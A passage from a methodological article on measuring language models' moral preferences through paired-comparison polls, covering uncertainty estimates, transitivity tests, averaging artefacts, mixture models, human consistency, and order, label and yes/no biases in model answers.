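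22.75 + 16 + 21 + 18.75 + 4 × 24.75 = 177.5

The square root, 13.3 votes, is the standard error, so the lead is 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −6 to 46 votes, so R could be ahead. The smallest of the other five gaps, between S and Q, is more than four standard errors.

If the true shares are those in the table, a poll would need about 350 votes on each pair for a four-in-five chance of separating Q from R by their selection rates. Using only the direct vote between Q and R, it would need about 780 votes on that pair. Selection rates require fewer votes per pair because they also include the comparisons with S and P, and Q did slightly better than R against both.

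We can also measure the uncertainty by resampling the votes, which is called bootstrapping. For each pair, we draw 100 votes at random from the 100 we have, putting each one back before drawing the next. One resample might give Q a 61 to 39 win over R, and another might give R a 52 to 48 win. We work out the selection rates and ranks from the new votes, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. In the example, R finishes ahead of Q in about 6 per cent of the repetitions, while S almost always comes first and P last. The middle 95 per cent of each scenario's ranks gives its interval, which is 1 for S, 2 to 3 for both Q and R, and 4 for P.

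If the same 100 people had answered all six questions, we should resample people and keep each person's answers together. Someone who thinks theft is the worst offence will choose S three times, and those three votes are not independent. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk resample participants this way, usually more than 500 times. In their simulations, the intervals were about the right width on average, but individual intervals could be too wide or too narrow, especially with few participants.

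Resampled ranks have a more serious problem when several scenarios are nearly tied. Suppose the population considers ten scenarios equally bad. One will come first by luck. Every resample is drawn from the same votes, so that scenario will tend to stay near the top, and its interval will suggest a real lead. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) warns that such intervals are too narrow for journals with similar scores. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks altogether, since institutions often differ only slightly. Moral scenarios that a designer has matched for severity are also likely to differ only slightly.

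A safer method is to test the differences first and work out the ranks from them. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, count how many items are clearly above a given item and how many are clearly below it. With n items, its rank lies between

1 + (number clearly above) and n − (number clearly below)

Only S is clearly above Q and only P is clearly below it, so Q's rank is between 2 and 3. R gets the same interval. The tests need a stricter threshold than usual, because with many pairs some differences will look clear by chance. With six pairs, dividing the usual 5 per cent error rate by six raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.64, which doesn't change the conclusions here.

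Bazylik and colleagues applied their method to an Australian survey in which each person named one political party. Among 234 respondents in Greater Melbourne, the method's interval for the Greens' rank contained only fourth place. A version that bootstrapped the differences gave an interval from third to seventh, so the choice of test can matter a lot. Their exact test was designed for single choices from a whole list. A paired-comparison poll would need its own test of the differences, though the counting rule would be the same.

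When a list of scenarios is long, the votes usually can't reliably order many of the neighbours in the ranking. If 50 scenarios have selection rates spread evenly from 20 to 80 per cent, neighbours are about 1.2 points apart. Even with 100 votes on every pair, or 122,500 in all, the standard error of the difference between two neighbours' rates is about 1 point.

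## Checking that the answers form a ranking

A ranking by selection rate can hide a cycle. Suppose 100 people vote on which act is worse in each of three pairs. Running over the squirrel beats cheating at cards by 90 to 10, cheating at cards beats ignoring the curfew by 80 to 20, and ignoring the curfew beats running over the squirrel by 75 to 25. The selection rates are then 57.5 per cent for the squirrel, 47.5 for the curfew and 45 for the cards. This ranks the squirrel as worse than the curfew and the curfew as worse than the cards, although most voters judged both pairs the other way round.

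Bradley-Terry scores would hide the cycle too, so to find it we have to go back to the individual pairs.

### Four tests for a ranking

The table shows the results of four tests on invented polls about scenarios A, B and C. Each row gives the percentages of voters who chose A over B, B over C, and A over C.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | 90 per cent | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
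| 95 | 95 | 98 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 70 | 60 | 75 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 80 | 70 | 60 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| 98 | 97 | 91 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 80 | 80 | 30 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

A poll passes the weak test if some ranking agrees with every majority. If 80 per cent choose A over B, 70 per cent choose B over C and 60 per cent choose A over C, the poll passes, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities. If those figures are 60, 60 and 40, it fails, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The 90 per cent test also requires every majority to be at least 90 per cent. Wasson and colleagues call these tests the weak utility model and the high certainty model.

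The strong test is strong stochastic transitivity, described in the previous section. If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. For example, if 80% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 60% choose A over C, the votes fail because 60 is less than 80. The true percentages pass this test under any model that gives each scenario one score and adds the same kind of independent noise to every score, as Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V do.

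The mixture test allows for several rankings. Each answer comes from one of them, drawn at random, and each ranking is consistent in itself. In a crowd the rankings might belong to different people, and in a single person they might be different moods. Take the votes of 80, 80 and 30. If 80 per cent of the draws put A above B and 80 per cent put B above C, at least 60 per cent must do both, and any ranking that does both puts A above C. So A should beat C at least 60 per cent of the time, but it only gets 30. In general, three scenarios pass if

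0 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

Votes of 60, 60 and 40 form a cycle but pass this test, as do the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo. Votes of 98, 97 and 91 fail it, although they follow a single order by huge majorities, because at least 95 per cent of the draws would have to put A above C.

With up to five scenarios, it's enough to check every set of three in this way. With six or more, the percentages have to meet further conditions. For their seven scenarios, Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 possible orders and had a computer search for a mix of them that reproduced all 21 percentages.

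The weak test is nearly useless on very short lists. Three scenarios make three pairs, with eight possible combinations of winners. Six of those fit a ranking, so a respondent who answered by tossing a coin would pass 75 per cent of the time. That chance falls to 37.5 per cent with four scenarios and 0.24 per cent with seven, so passing on a longer list is much stronger evidence that the answers weren't random.

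### Cycles that arise by chance

With human voters, the percentages are estimates, and chance can create a cycle or hide one. If opinion is evenly split on all three pairs, about a quarter of polls will show a cycle. Before claiming that a particular cycle is real, a researcher should check that an even split would be unlikely to produce any of the three majorities. With 100 votes on each pair, that requires majorities of about 60 to 40. Someone who searches a long list for cycles needs larger majorities, because 50 scenarios contain 19,600 sets of three in which a cycle could appear by chance.

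A high count of cycles doesn't necessarily show irrationality, because it could come from someone with circular views or from someone who finds the scenarios about equally bad and guesses. In a commentary on the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised its use of an ad hoc index of this sort, which they thought had no basis in any model of how people choose. They reclassified the study's participants with the weak test and the mixture test instead.

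### Sixty sets of answers from five models

Wasson and colleagues ran the weak, 90 per cent and mixture tests on answers they collected from five language models between January and April 2026. They asked about all 21 pairs in each of the six severity blocks, in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers per model. Because the percentages are first-token probabilities, they have no sampling error.

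| Model | Weak (of 12) | 90 per cent (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Blocks with the same ranking in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 2 of 30 |

Random answers would pass the weak test about once in 400 sets, so 36 passes out of 60 clearly show that the answers have some structure. But only GPT-5.2 often followed a ranking decisively. DeepSeek, for example, passed the weak test nine times but never reached 90 per cent on every pair.

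The structure also depended heavily on which scenario came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, swapping the order changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the sets of three scenarios that prevented one. Some of these changes were small. In GPT-5.2's first block, only two neighbouring scenarios changed places. In two of the four stable cases, the model repeated the same cycle in both orders. These were GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek in block 2, and both cycles involved a staff member who interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy who tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general who says he would never buy an American product. A cycle that appears in both orders is better evidence of a real inconsistency than one that appears in only one.

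Some of the changes were almost complete reversals. In block 1, Grok first ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the worst of the seven and the ambassador's jokes about Americans as the least bad. With the order swapped, it ranked the jokes as the worst and the man as the least bad. The swapped set also passed all three tests, so Grok gave at least 90 per cent to each choice in this odd ranking.

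Answers can pass every test for a consistent ranking without reflecting any moral judgement. Suppose a model always answers "1", and the researcher always shows first whichever scenario is higher on a list. The answers will rank the scenarios in the list's order, and swapping the scenarios in each pair will reverse the ranking. Whether Grok did something like this depends on which scenario the researchers put first in each pair, and a poll that used only one order could not have detected it. Wasson and colleagues treat a consistent ranking as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be weighing moral values.

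The failures are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports whether each set passed but not by how much it failed. Percentages of 51 for A over B, 51 for B over C and 49 for A over C fail the weak test, but a change of one point would fix them. The mixture test is even stricter near 100 per cent. If a model gives 100 per cent to A over B and to B over C, it must also give 100 per cent to A over C, and even 99 fails. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90 per cent test failed the mixture test, and calling those sets disordered would mislead readers. A computer check like this needs some tolerance for rounding, but the paper leaves its value blank. It would help if researchers reported the smallest change to the percentages that would turn each failure into a pass.

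### How averaging produces a tidy order

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 percentages for each pair of principles, as many studies do, and tested the results. GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, although Gemini had not passed the mixture test on any of its 12 separate sets. All four models put physical care first and loyalty last, with only small differences in between.

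An invented example with two sets of answers shows how this happens:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90 | 90 | 30 | none (a cycle) |
| Set 2 | 60 | 30 | 95 | A, C, B |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 62.5 | A, B, C |

Both sets fail the mixture test, one because the rate of choosing A over C is too low and the other because it is too high. Their average passes because the two errors largely cancel, but it has an order that neither set had.

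If several sets of answers pass the mixture test, their average also passes, because each set is a blend of rankings and the average is a larger blend of the same rankings. Sets that fail can also average to one that passes. With the weak test, sets that pass can average to one that fails. Wasson and colleagues give an example with scores for A over B, B over C and A over C. Scores of 90, 60 and 90 fit the order A, B, C, and scores of 20, 90 and 0 fit B, C, A, but their average of 55, 75 and 45 is a cycle. Llama 4 passed the weak test on four separate sets, but its averaged answers failed.

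Wasson and colleagues conclude that the shared hierarchy is an artefact of averaging. They say the averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate rankings. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's table shows that GPT-5.2's ranking in block 4 matched its averaged ranking in both orders.

Calling the two ends of the list an artefact also seems too strong. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 separate rankings, so its place at the top of the average reflects a common tendency, though that tendency may come from the more severe physical-care scenarios. Averaging over the two orders is also a standard way to cancel a preference for whichever scenario comes first. But it is a mistake to treat the average as a description of how the model will answer a particular set of questions, so researchers should test the separate sets before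 averaging them.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues also found that a single ranking doesn't fit the answers. They argue that a language model may hold several orderings, each consistent in itself, and that cycles appear when the answers are combined. They point out that a model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and compare the model to a parliament.

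Their seven models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The four tasks, each with 50 items, were to choose the funnier joke, the larger American city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable collision. Each item in that task was a type of person, such as a male athlete or an old woman, and the state of the crossing signal if there was one. They showed each model every pair of items repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

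They first tested whether one ordering plus random noise could have produced the answers. They sorted the items by average winning percentage, went through every set of three, and measured how far the result between the top and bottom items fell short of what the strong test requires. The average shortfall is never exactly zero in real data, because of noise. To find out how large a shortfall noise alone would produce, they fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a chance of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 polls from it and compared their average shortfalls with the real one.

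The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases. In one inconsistent set of choices, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess over the simulated shortfalls remained when the wording and order were kept fixed. On the Moral Machine questions, it was typically between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. With this many answers, though, even a trivial excess counts as statistically significant, and for Qwen 3.6 on city populations it was only 0.02 points.

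Chawla and colleagues claim to have ruled out any single ordering with independent noise. However, their simulation uses an item's average winning percentage in place of its true score, and their own derivation shows that this is an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. The larger excesses are probably real, but the test supports a slightly weaker claim than the one they make.

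They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. To produce an answer, the mixture picks ordering k with probability w(k). It then either tosses a fair coin, with probability a(k), or chooses by the strengths π in that ordering:

p(i,j) = Σ w(k) × [a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) × π(i,k)/(π(i,k) + π(j,k))]

To check the mixture, they hid all the answers on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the hidden percentages. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Its improvement over the single model was largest on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

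On the Moral Machine, the number of orderings varied widely between models. Chawla and colleagues measure this with an effective number, which is 1 if a model uses only one ordering and 5 if it uses five equally. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals, scored 1.00, while DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.89. Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 4, scored 1.93, and the overall rankings of the two Gemmas were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

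They also fitted the mixture to human votes from the original experiment and found three orderings. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's. Another, with 26 per cent, was roughly the reverse, with doctors, executives and law-abiding people ranked above children and pregnant women. The third, with 15 per cent, was unrelated to Gemma 4's. These are shares of comparisons, not people, so somebody who protected a child on one question and a doctor on the next could have contributed to two orderings. Even so, a single ranking of the combined votes would have hidden a substantial minority view.

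### Whether mixed orderings explain the cycles

The two papers conflict more directly than they first appear to. A Bradley-Terry model gives the same percentages as drawing a complete ranking at random from a suitable set, and a coin toss gives the same percentages as drawing from all rankings equally. A blend of such draws is still a draw from some set of rankings, so every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit would pass the mixture test of Wasson and colleagues. The 47 sets of answers that failed that test therefore cannot have come from such a mixture, however many orderings it contained. Neither paper makes this connection, but it follows from their definitions.

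The conflict might still be smaller than it looks. Wasson and colleagues required a nearly exact fit, so some of the 47 failures may have missed by a fraction of a point. Chawla and colleagues only required the mixture to predict better than a single ordering, which a model can do without fitting well. Suppose scenario A is chosen over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 20% of the time, which is a strong cycle. A single Bradley-Terry model gives all three scenarios the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 30 points. The closest mixture predicts 67%, 67% and 33%, which reduces the error to 13 points but still makes the cycle weaker than it really is.

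The results of Chawla and colleagues also show signs of poor fit. Gemma 4 broke the strong test on the Moral Machine by more than noise would explain, typically by 3.3 points, yet the mixture found only one ordering in its answers, which can't explain the excess. In all, eight of the 28 combinations of model and task had an effective number of orderings of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 may be too low, because the method allowed at most five. In tests on artificial data, the method was also less reliable with five orderings than with fewer.

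Pooling is probably a more serious problem. Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed when they tested for a single ordering, but they fitted the mixture model to answers pooled over all four wordings and both orders. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, half of Grok's answers to block 1 follow one ranking or something close to it, and the other half follow nearly the reverse. If we pooled these answers, a mixture model could describe them as two opposed moral outlooks with equal weight, even though the two halves differed only in which scenario came first. Some of the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found may also be effects of the wording or the order of the scenarios.

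The factual tasks also count against reading the orderings as values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on city populations, where there is one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", but they call the same pattern value pluralism when the questions are moral. The votes alone can't show whether this is right, since confusion about a moral question could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for what the orderings represent, and that noise affecting several items together could produce similar results.

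The two studies also had no models in common. Wasson and colleagues tested mostly large commercial systems without step-by-step reasoning, while Chawla and colleagues used smaller ones and let some of them reason before answering. A fairer test would take the answers that Chawla and colleagues collected under one wording and one order, and check whether any mix of rankings fits them within sampling error. Until someone does this, a mix of rankings is a reasonable description of some models' answers, but the evidence that it causes the cycles is weak.

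### Whether people's answers form a ranking

People seem to do better on these tests. Wasson and colleagues based their study on the human study in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025). According to its conference abstract, all 28 participants passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Stricter limits on error fitted poorly, as they did with the language models. Wasson and colleagues add that most of these people ranked physical care first and loyalty last.

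The results of 28 out of 28 for people and 36 out of 60 for language models are not directly comparable, so they don't show that people are much more consistent. Researchers can only estimate a person's percentages from repeated answers, so the human tests allowed for sampling error, and a small departure from a ranking could be attributed to chance. The language model tests used exact probabilities and made no such allowance. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of research that combines answers across items or conditions, which makes the mixture test easier to pass. The human result is probably most comparable to the result for the models' averaged answers, where four of the five models passed both tests.

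People don't always give the same answer twice, so questions put to them need to be repeated. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed the same people the same pairs of patients in ten sessions and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

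Those samples were small, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 404 people. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new random order each time. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. The 404 were the only ones of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions, so the general public may be less consistent.

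Even modest inconsistency of this kind can make it look as if someone with a firm ranking has none. Suppose a person has a definite order for seven scenarios but departs from it at random in 10 per cent of their answers. If they go through the 21 pairs once, their answers will fit a ranking only about 22 per cent of the time, and will otherwise contain at least one cycle. This probably overstates the problem, because real departures happen more often on pairs that are close in the ranking, where they are less likely to create a cycle. Still, one cycle in one set of answers is very weak evidence that a person has no ranking.

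Not all the changes were random slips. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, the models for the same person differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to rely on fewer of the patients' details over time. Others varied in no clear direction, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. If someone changes their mind between sessions, their combined answers mix two rankings and may contain a cycle, even if their answers within each session were consistent. Pollsters can check for this by repeating a few pairs within a session and again some days later. Random slips should be about equally common in both cases, whereas changes of mind will mostly show up between sessions.

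## Putting the polls to a language model and comparing it with people

Before polling a language model, a researcher has to specify exactly which model it is. "ChatGPT" is not specific enough, because its maker replaces the model behind it from time to time. A model's behaviour can change even when its version name doesn't, and Huang (2026) documents one such case in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The record of a poll should therefore include the version, dates, full prompts and settings.

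Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, affects the percentages more than any other setting. Before each draw, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3. It will answer "1" 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 80 per cent at 0.6, and 99 per cent at 0.2. The more likely answer is the same at every temperature, so a low temperature is harmless if we only want to know which answer that is. Anyone who compares the percentages with those from a human poll should use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

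Users of chat websites don't set the temperature themselves. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a study in which researchers gave dilemmas to ChatGPT and to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, through their ordinary websites with the default settings. The answers are close to what the public sees, but another researcher would find the percentages hard to reproduce.

Each question should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The researcher should ask about every pair in both orders, with more than one set of labels (such as 1 and 2, or A and B) and in several wordings that mean the same thing. Seven scenarios make 21 pairs, so two orders, two sets of labels, three wordings and 20 answers to each version require 5,040 questions. That would be a lot to ask of people, but Huang put more than 1.35 million questions to ten models.

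### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to choose, and how a researcher treats these replies can change the result. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini was asked 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. It said yes in 40.1 per cent of its replies and no in 19.4 per cent, avoided a clear answer in 7.4 per cent, and refused outright in 33.1 per cent. If we count only the yes and no replies, o1-mini favours pushing by 67 per cent to 33, but that result hides the fact that about two in five replies gave no clear answer.

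Some studies push the model to choose. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up message telling the model to pick one of the options. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, told reluctant models not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions. If a model still gave no valid answer to one version of a question, they scored that version as 50–50. This simplifies the averages, but it makes a model that always refuses look the same as one that is evenly divided. It is better to report refusals separately, along with any instruction that discouraged them.

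### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

First-token probabilities take little computation to obtain and have no sampling error, but they only cover the beginning of a reply. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.35, "2" a probability of 0.15 and "I" a probability of 0.45, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives scenario 1 a 70 per cent share. But "I" is probably the start of "I can't choose", so the most likely reply is a refusal. A study that rescales should report how much probability it left out. The same answer can also start in several ways, such as "1", "Scenario" or "The", and a program that looks only for "1" will miss the others. Some companies don't release the probabilities, which is why Scherrer and colleagues sampled answers.

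Sampling shows the whole reply, but it costs money, introduces random error and requires a rule for sorting replies into answers. The standard error of an evenly split result is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 1.6 with 1,000. More samples improve the estimate only for the particular prompt used, and can't show how the model would have answered with the scenarios in the opposite order.

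If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities at the start of its reply don't represent its final choice. Reading them at the end of the reasoning doesn't work either, because the reasoning has usually settled on one answer by then. That answer may have a probability near 1, even though a second run could produce different reasoning and the opposite answer. The researcher has to run the whole process many times.

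Language models can answer very differently with and without reasoning. When the researchers asked whether to pull a lever to divert the trolley, GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, while o1-mini, which reasons before answering, said yes 99.2 per cent of the time. The models differ, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Comparing one model with reasoning on and off is fairer, but requesting reasoning doesn't always produce it. When Huang set Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to a low level of reasoning, it did none on 96.5 per cent of the questions. Studies should therefore report how much reasoning took place.

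### A model that picks whatever comes first

Suppose a model chooses the first scenario listed 80 per cent of the time, whatever the scenarios are. If a researcher always lists running over a squirrel before cheating at cards, the answers will look like a strong judgement that running over a squirrel is worse, and if the order is reversed, they will look like an equally strong judgement that cheating is worse. Averaged over both orders, the model chooses each scenario 50 per cent of the time. The table compares this model, labelled B, with three others.

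| | Squirrel chosen when listed first | Squirrel chosen when listed second | Average | Uncertainty within each order | Inconsistency between orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Model C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Model B's 50 per cent doesn't show that it weighed the two acts and found them equally bad, because we could get the same numbers after replacing the squirrel with a murder. Even model A, which has no order effect, may just be guessing. To find out, we can include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a murder and an overdue library book. A model that is indifferent between the squirrel and the cards should still choose the murder almost every time.

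Model D prefers the squirrel, but it is also more likely to choose a scenario when it is listed first. Averaging the percentages from the two orders gives 70 per cent for the squirrel, but this may understate the preference, because a share already at 90 per cent has little room to rise. The alternative is to add a term δ to the Bradley-Terry model for being listed first, so that the log odds of choosing scenario i are λ(i) − λ(j) + δ when it comes first and λ(i) − λ(j) − δ when it comes second. The log odds are 2.2 for 90 per cent and 0 for 50 per cent. Their average is 1.1, which corresponds to 75 per cent. Averaging percentages can therefore make a model with strong order effects look less opinionated than it would be without them.

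The last two columns of the table use measures from Scherrer and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey of almost 1,400 dilemmas mentioned near the beginning. They put each dilemma to 28 models in six forms. In one template the model answered A or B, in another it repeated the action it would choose word for word, and in the third it said yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. Each template came in both orders. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p is

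H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 0.72 for an 80 to 20 split and 1 for an even one. To measure uncertainty, the researchers calculated the entropy of the answers to each form of the question and took the average. To measure inconsistency, they calculated how far the answers to each form diverged from the average over all forms, on average. They subtracted this from 1 to get a consistency score. When every form has equal weight, uncertainty and inconsistency add up to the entropy of the averaged answers. Models A, B and C all have an averaged entropy of 1, but it comes entirely from uncertainty in A and entirely from inconsistency in C.

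On the dilemmas with an obvious answer, several of the smallest models looked uncertain overall, but for different reasons. OpenAI's models were fairly certain each time, but their answers changed with the template and with which action came first. The models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, were uncertain on every form of the question and answered them all similarly.

The cut-offs were lenient, though. Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as certain if its average entropy was below about 0.7, and as consistent if its consistency score was above 0.6. A model that chose whichever action was listed first 83 per cent of the time, on every form of every dilemma, would score 0.66 on both measures and pass, even though it ignored the content. The scores make it easy to compare many models, but readers also need the percentages for each order.

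### Preferences that came from the layout

Researchers have often put questions from the Moral Machine to language models. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Takemoto generated many crash scenarios by computer and asked four models whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" was better. He used the answers to estimate how much each model favoured sparing the young over the old, people over pets, and so on. Most of the models appeared to share the human preferences for saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

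*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that the scenarios were unbalanced. When the two cases differed in age, choosing Case 1 counted as sparing the old 76 per cent of the time. Choosing Case 1 also usually counted as sparing pets, men and people of higher status. A model that always chose the same case would therefore have appeared to favour the old if it chose Case 1, or the young if it chose Case 2.

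Oh and Demberg then gave the same scenarios to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, but changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model chose (B) in almost all its valid answers, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. The imbalance can't fully explain the results with the original labels, because Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53 per cent of its valid answers. If it had done so regardless of content, it would have spared the old only about 51.5 per cent of the time. Still, a preference that reverses when the labels change is of little use for describing the model's values.

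With balanced scenarios, some of the preferences disappeared. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99 per cent of its answers, and most of its estimated preferences were close to zero. GPT-4 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had some clear preferences, but these differed on many points from the ones Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg also tested 16 versions of the prompt with small differences in wording and format. They separated the instructions from the scenarios with different symbols, turned a command into a question, and tried to prevent refusals by telling the model never to start its response with "I". Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 19 per cent of cases when the two scenarios swapped places. It gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 per cent of cases, but agreement across 16 versions is a severe test. If each of the other 15 versions had an independent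 13 per cent chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same across all 16 in only about 12 per cent of cases. Some answers would also have changed without any rewording, since the temperature was 0.6.

Swapping the scenarios and swapping their labels in separate tests can help to identify why a model's choice changes. Mistral 7B changed its choice 78 per cent of the time when the scenarios swapped places, but only 10 per cent of the time when just the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were swapped. A preference for a position fits these results better than a preference for a particular label, which is Oh and Demberg's explanation, because a model that preferred "Case 1" would have switched scenarios when the label moved.

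The researchers checked that the models could follow the instructions by adding cases with an obvious answer, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B got these right 99 per cent of the time with the Case labels and 94 per cent with A and B. Llama 2 7B was right 90 per cent of the time with the Case labels but only 51 per cent with A and B, about the same as guessing. Printing (B) before (A) caused errors even for better models, reducing the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 97 to 48 per cent. To vary the labels, it is probably safer to use different sets than to print a familiar set backwards.

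Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't do the moral reasoning that these dilemmas require, but their results for Llama 3.1 70B seem more mixed. In one analysis, they took cases that differed in a single respect and compared the model's original answer with two it gave after the scenarios had swapped places, one for each set of labels. The three answers were not all the same in 4 per cent of the choices between people and pets, and in 76 per cent of the choices between men and women. Three coin tosses would differ 75 per cent of the time, so the model was consistent about people and pets but no better than chance about sex. Many people would think it should be consistent about the first and have no preference about the second. The model was less consistent under other rewordings, and swapping the labels made even its choices between people and pets inconsistent in 54 per cent of cases.

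### The pull of a word, a position and a verdict

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that language models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no moral questions, a bias they didn't find in people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a study comparing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In another part of the research, they took stories from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked about both acting and not acting. According to 404 Media, the gap between yes and no averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in four models.

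Answering "no" both times can be consistent, since someone may think that neither lending your brother money nor refusing would be wrong. However, people could also answer this way, and the gap in their answers was much smaller.

Huang tried to find out what produces the gap. Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of breaking a promise to save a life, and separately whether it opposes doing so. If it says "no" to both, it may favour the word "no", favour whichever answer is printed last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Asking both questions can't separate these explanations. Huang tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 published dilemmas, running several of the models at more than one level of reasoning.

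For each dilemma, let p₊ be the chance that the model favours an action when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it takes a "no". The bias is

b = p₊ − p₋

A consistent model has a bias of 0, and one that always answers "no" has a bias of −1. With "yes" printed first, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average bias of −0.91, the largest in the study. Huang's figures imply that it was −0.49 with "no" printed first. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias towards the word "no", because the effect of the printed order cancels out. Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures the bias towards the answer printed last.

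The word "no" still expresses a rejection, so Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which answer. If Sonnet 4.5 had been rejecting both proposals, perhaps because it neither approved nor opposed, it should have done so with these labels too. But the effect of the verdict was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, so for this model the bias came almost entirely from the answer's wording and position.

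OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. At its lowest reasoning setting, its bias was only −0.08 when it answered yes or no, so it would have passed a standard check. With neutral labels, the pull of the verdict was +0.42, meaning that it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. A pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled this out when the labels were "yes" and "no". The tendency to affirm persisted when Huang used other sets of labels.

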